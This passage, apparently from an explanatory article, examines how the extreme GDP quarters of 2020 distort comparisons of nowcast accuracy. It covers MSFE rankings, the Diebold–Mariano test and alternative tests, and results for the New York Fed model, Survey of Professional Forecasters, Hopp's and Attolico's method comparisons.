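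The model has the lower mean squared forecast error (MSFE), 93.6 compared with 97.0, although it was worse in nine quarters and nearly useless in the tenth, when GDP collapsed. Because MSFE squares each error, being one point closer in the collapse outweighs being one point further off in twenty ordinary quarters.

Something very similar happened to the New York Fed nowcasts made 20 weeks before the release. By the end of 2019, their running total against the historical mean was about +58. For the second quarter of 2020, Siliverstovs's MSFEs imply a nowcast of roughly +1% and a historical mean of about +2.8%. Growth was −31.7%, so the misses were about 32.7 and 34.5 points. The difference in their squares was about −120, twice the size of the nowcasts' deficit from the previous 72 quarters. As Siliverstovs points out, this one observation reversed the ranking. The reversal is not evidence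 of skill, because a nowcast of +1% gave no warning of a collapse.

The same quarter also distorted the averages that show how the model improved as data arrived. Up to 2019, its MSFE fell from 5.6 at 20 weeks before the release to 2.2 at the release. With the first two quarters of 2020 included, the MSFE is lowest seven weeks before the release, at 3.7, and then rises to 6.8. Almost all of that increase comes from the late nowcasts for 2020 Q2, so it is not evidence that the last seven weeks of data generally made the nowcasts worse.

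Siliverstovs suggests a second plot as a check. It shows the relative MSFE as quarters are added one at a time, from the smallest difference between the two methods' squared errors to the largest. If one method takes the lead only when the last few quarters are added, its lead depends on those quarters.

### Testing whether a difference is due to chance

Economists usually assess a gap in accuracy with the Diebold–Mariano test. Its statistic is

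DM = √n · d̄ / s

where n is the number of quarters and d̄ is the average difference between the two methods' squared errors. The denominator s is the standard deviation of those differences, adjusted for any correlation between quarters. If the methods are equally accurate, the statistic should lie between about −2 and +2 in 95% of samples. Values outside that range count as significant.

Iacone and colleagues prove that one sufficiently large difference deprives the test of its power. Suppose that the difference is D in one quarter and negligible in all the others. The average is then D/n and the standard deviation is close to |D|/√n, which gives

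DM ≈ √n · (D/n) / (|D|/√n) = ±1

The size of D cancels out because a larger D raises the average and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the statistic stays well inside the range that chance could produce. With k equally large differences, the same algebra gives √k, ignoring the adjustment for correlation, so it would take at least four such quarters to reach 2.

One extreme quarter can also make strong evidence look weak. If a model's squared error is on average 2 lower than a benchmark's over 80 quarters, and the difference has a standard deviation of 4, the statistic is −4.5, which is strong evidence for the model. Adding a quarter in which the model's squared error is 1,000 lower raises the average advantage to 14.3, but it also raises the standard deviation to 110, so the statistic shrinks to −1.2.

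Iacone and colleagues found this effect in real forecasts. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a benchmark that assumes zero growth in current-price GDP. The forecasters ought to beat this benchmark easily.

| Sample | RMSFE, professional forecasters | RMSFE, zero growth | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 Q1 to 2019 Q4 | 0.37 | 1.66 | −7.27 |
| 2000 Q1 to 2020 Q3 | 0.59 | 3.77 | −1.92 |

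*Quarterly growth, not annualised, in percentage points. The statistic is significant beyond ±2.03.*

Adding three quarters of 2020 lowered the ratio of the forecasters' error to the benchmark's from 22% to 16%. But the difference in accuracy between the forecasters and a forecast of no growth was no longer statistically significant.

*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2022) reviews methods for judging forecasts when accuracy changes over time. One of them, the fluctuation test, calculates nearly the same statistic over a moving window. It did not solve the problem here. With a window of about 25 quarters, its strongest value went from −5.83 to −2.49 when the 2020 data came in, below the threshold of 3.01 in absolute value. The window suits gradual changes in accuracy that last for years, but the pandemic affected only two or three of its quarters.

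Iacone and colleagues therefore recommend two tests designed for brief events. One of them, the S test, is for a crisis with known dates. It compares how far the difference in squared errors departs from its average during the crisis with how far it departs in ordinary quarters. For the first three quarters of 2020, the statistic was 7,576, against a threshold of 10.9. The test can also adjust for correlation between quarters, but that calculation must exclude the 2020 data. When they were included, the statistic was only 0.21, against a threshold of 1.92, because the crisis inflated the variance here too.

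The MAX procedure requires only approximate dates. It checks whether the largest difference in a recent period exceeds the largest in all earlier quarters. The largest in 2020 was 96.8, and the largest before that was 6.0. If nothing had changed, the probability that the largest of the 83 differences would fall in the last three quarters would have been 3/83, or 3.6%.

In simulations with 80 quarters, one forecaster's information was noisier in the final quarter only, with eight times the usual variance. The Diebold–Mariano test detected this in 3% of samples, the MAX procedure in 61% and the S test in 67%. When the information was noisier throughout, with four times the usual variance, the Diebold–Mariano test detected it every time, but the S test detected it no more often than its false-alarm rate of about 5%.

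The newer tests cannot replace the old one because they test whether the gap between two methods was unusual in the crisis, which was obvious for 2020 without a test. Since they use squares, they also do not show which method gained.

### Whether to leave the crisis out

Iacone and colleagues recommend excluding short, highly unstable periods when comparing forecasts, and they keep this advice in the version that *The Econometrics Journal* published in 2026. It makes sense as a way to stop a few extreme quarters from obscuring the evidence that ordinary quarters provide. Eighty quarters of data showed clearly that professional forecasters beat a zero-growth forecast, and nothing in 2020 was a reason to doubt that.

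Nowcasts matter most in crises, and Siliverstovs's results show how much leaving out a recession could hide. Ten weeks before the release, the New York Fed nowcast had an RMSFE of 1.7 points in expansions, compared with 1.5 for the historical mean. In the 2007–09 recession, the nowcast's RMSFE was 2.8 points and the historical mean's was 5.4. A central bank that relied on a comparison without the recession would choose the historical mean. Its RMSFE would be 0.2 points lower in expansions but 2.6 points higher in the recession, when policy mistakes do the most damage.

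Reporting calm and crisis quarters separately, as Siliverstovs recommends, meets both concerns. There are enough calm quarters for a formal test, but so few crisis quarters that it is better to list their errors individually. Readers can then see whether a method won because it gave a useful warning or because it missed a collapse by 33 points when another method missed it by 35.

Recessions and expansions need to be defined carefully, however, because GDP growth can also swing sharply in an expansion. The pandemic recession ended in April 2020, so the record rebound in the third quarter counts as part of an expansion. The original New York Fed nowcast missed that rebound by about 19 percentage points, and the historical mean missed it by about 30. Adding that one quarter to Siliverstovs's 65 expansion quarters would raise the nowcast's final advantage in expansions from 2% to more than 50%.

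Separate results for expansions and recessions do not provide a rule for switching methods either. To use the historical mean in expansions and the model in recessions, a forecaster would need to know which kind of quarter it is, but the NBER dates recessions only long after the fact. The forecaster has to choose a method before then, and can only decide how much accuracy to give up in ordinary times in exchange for a warning of recession.

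### Rankings from one crisis to the next

The method that performs best in one crisis may not perform best in another. Hopp tested twelve methods for nowcasting US GDP growth in three periods that included recessions. His benchmark was a model that uses only past growth and its own past errors.

| Method | 1972–83 | 2005–10 | 2016 to 2021 Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.55 (1st) | 0.65 (2nd) | 0.37 (2nd) |
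| Neural network with memory | 0.76 (3rd) | 0.64 (1st) | 0.30 (1st) |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.71 (2nd) | 0.86 (6th) | 0.51 (5th) |
| Ordinary regression | 0.84 (7th) | 0.98 (8th) | 0.48 (3rd) |
| Neural network without memory | 0.98 (11th) | 0.80 (5th) | 0.48 (4th) |

*RMSFE relative to the benchmark, averaged over nowcasts made at five points in time, with the rank among twelve methods in brackets.*

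Two methods ranked in the top three in every period, so the rankings are not pure chance. Most of the other methods' rankings changed a lot. Ordinary regression, which is prone to large errors when it includes many indicators, rose to third place in the period that included the pandemic.

The benchmark came last over that period as a whole, but Hopp found that it was the most accurate of the twelve methods in the first 16 quarters, before the pandemic. The ranking for the whole period therefore mostly reflects 2020 and 2021, which makes it a poor basis for choosing a method for a quiet year.

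Attolico's doctoral thesis, *Opening the Black Box* (2025), nowcasts Singapore's GDP growth from about seventy variables using nine statistical and machine-learning methods, and reports results for the COVID quarters separately. The table compares four of these methods with an autoregression on the last three quarters of growth.

| Method | 2017–19 | 2020 | 2021 to mid-2023 | Whole period | Whole period without 2020 |
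|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO (a regression that drops most variables) | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks coefficients) | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Regression on principal components | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Neural network with gated memory | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

*RMSFE relative to the autoregression. Values below one mean that the method was more accurate. The dates of the sub-periods follow from the errors he reports.*

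The regression on principal components, which summarises the seventy variables in a few common patterns, was by far the best method in 2020. After 2020 it was the worst of the nine and slightly less accurate than the autoregression. Over the whole period it ranks third, and without the four quarters of 2020 it ranks last. The neural network, by contrast, has the lowest error without 2020 but ranks sixth when 2020 is included.

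In Attolico's results for Singapore, all nine methods beat the autoregression before the pandemic, most of them by more than half, which a single average would have concealed. Elaborate methods can therefore be useful in calm times. The indicators may have more to explain in Singapore because it is a small, very open economy whose growth varies more than US growth. The later period has only ten quarters, too few to establish a new ranking.

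### Accuracy after 2020

The New York Fed's 2023 model is a good test of whether a model that did well in 2020 kept its advantage afterwards, because Almuzara and colleagues list its reconstructed nowcasts up to the first quarter of 2023. Its final MSFE rose from 1.3 before the pandemic to 7.7 in the ten quarters from the end of 2020.

Growth was also harder to predict in those years, so the increase means little without a benchmark. The next table shows the simple rules applied to the same ten quarters, again using only the GDP figures available the day before each advance estimate.

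| Quarter | Advance estimate | Error, 2023 model | Error, constant growth | Error, zero growth | Error, no change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Q4 | +4.0 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +4.0 | −29.4 |
| 2021 Q1 | +6.4 | +1.2 | +4.1 | +6.4 | +2.1 |
| 2021 Q2 | +6.5 | +3.7 | +4.2 | +6.5 | +0.1 |
| 2021 Q3 | +2.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 | +2.0 | −4.7 |
| 2021 Q4 | +6.9 | +3.7 | +4.6 | +6.9 | +4.6 |
| 2022 Q1 | −1.4 | −5.5 | −3.7 | −1.4 | −8.3 |
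| 2022 Q2 | −0.9 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| 2022 Q3 | +2.6 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +2.6 | +3.2 |
| 2022 Q4 | +2.9 | +1.9 | +0.6 | +2.9 | −0.3 |
| 2023 Q1 | +1.1 | −0.8 | −1.2 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| **MSFE** | | **7.8** | **8.4** | **17.0** | **99.4** |

*Annualised US growth, %, and errors in percentage points. Constant growth is 2.3%. The model's MSFE differs slightly from the published 7.7 because the nowcasts in the table are rounded.*

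The model's MSFE was only 8% lower than that of a constant forecast of 2.3%, and only 3% lower than that of a constant 2.8%, which is about the historical mean that Siliverstovs's figures imply. The model and the 2.3% constant had the same mean absolute error, 2.4 points. For comparison, the historical mean had an MSFE of 4.0 against the advance estimates of 2002–19, about three times the new model's MSFE over most of those years.

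Even this small lead depends on individual quarters. The model's worst miss was in the first quarter of 2022, when the nowcast was +4.1% and BEA reported −1.4%. Without that quarter, the model's MSFE would be 33% lower than the constant's, but it would be 13% higher if the first quarter of 2021 were excluded instead. Ten quarters are too few to show whether the model still had an advantage.

The starting date can strongly affect comparisons with the no-change forecast. That forecast's miss in the fourth quarter of 2020 accounts for 87% of its total squared error. The model's MSFE is 92% lower than the no-change forecast's, but only 40% lower if the comparison starts one quarter later.

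New data also seemed to help less than before. In 2006–19, the model's MSFE fell from 2.2 at two months before the release to 1.5 at one month before and 1.3 at the end. After the pandemic, it was 8.0, 6.5 and 7.7 at the same points, so the final nowcasts were less accurate than those made four weeks earlier. The nowcasts' total movement per quarter, as measured by the New York Fed, also rose from an average of 4.8 points in 2017–19 to 26.5 points in 2021–22. Revised parameters and outlier estimates caused 19% of the later movement, up from 6%.

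Monthly data could still be informative despite these results. GDPNow's final nowcasts missed by an average of 0.65 points over the 17 quarters from 2021 to early 2025. Even if all of that error had fallen in the nine quarters up to early 2023, its average miss over those nine would have been 1.2 points, less than half the reconstructed model's 2.6.
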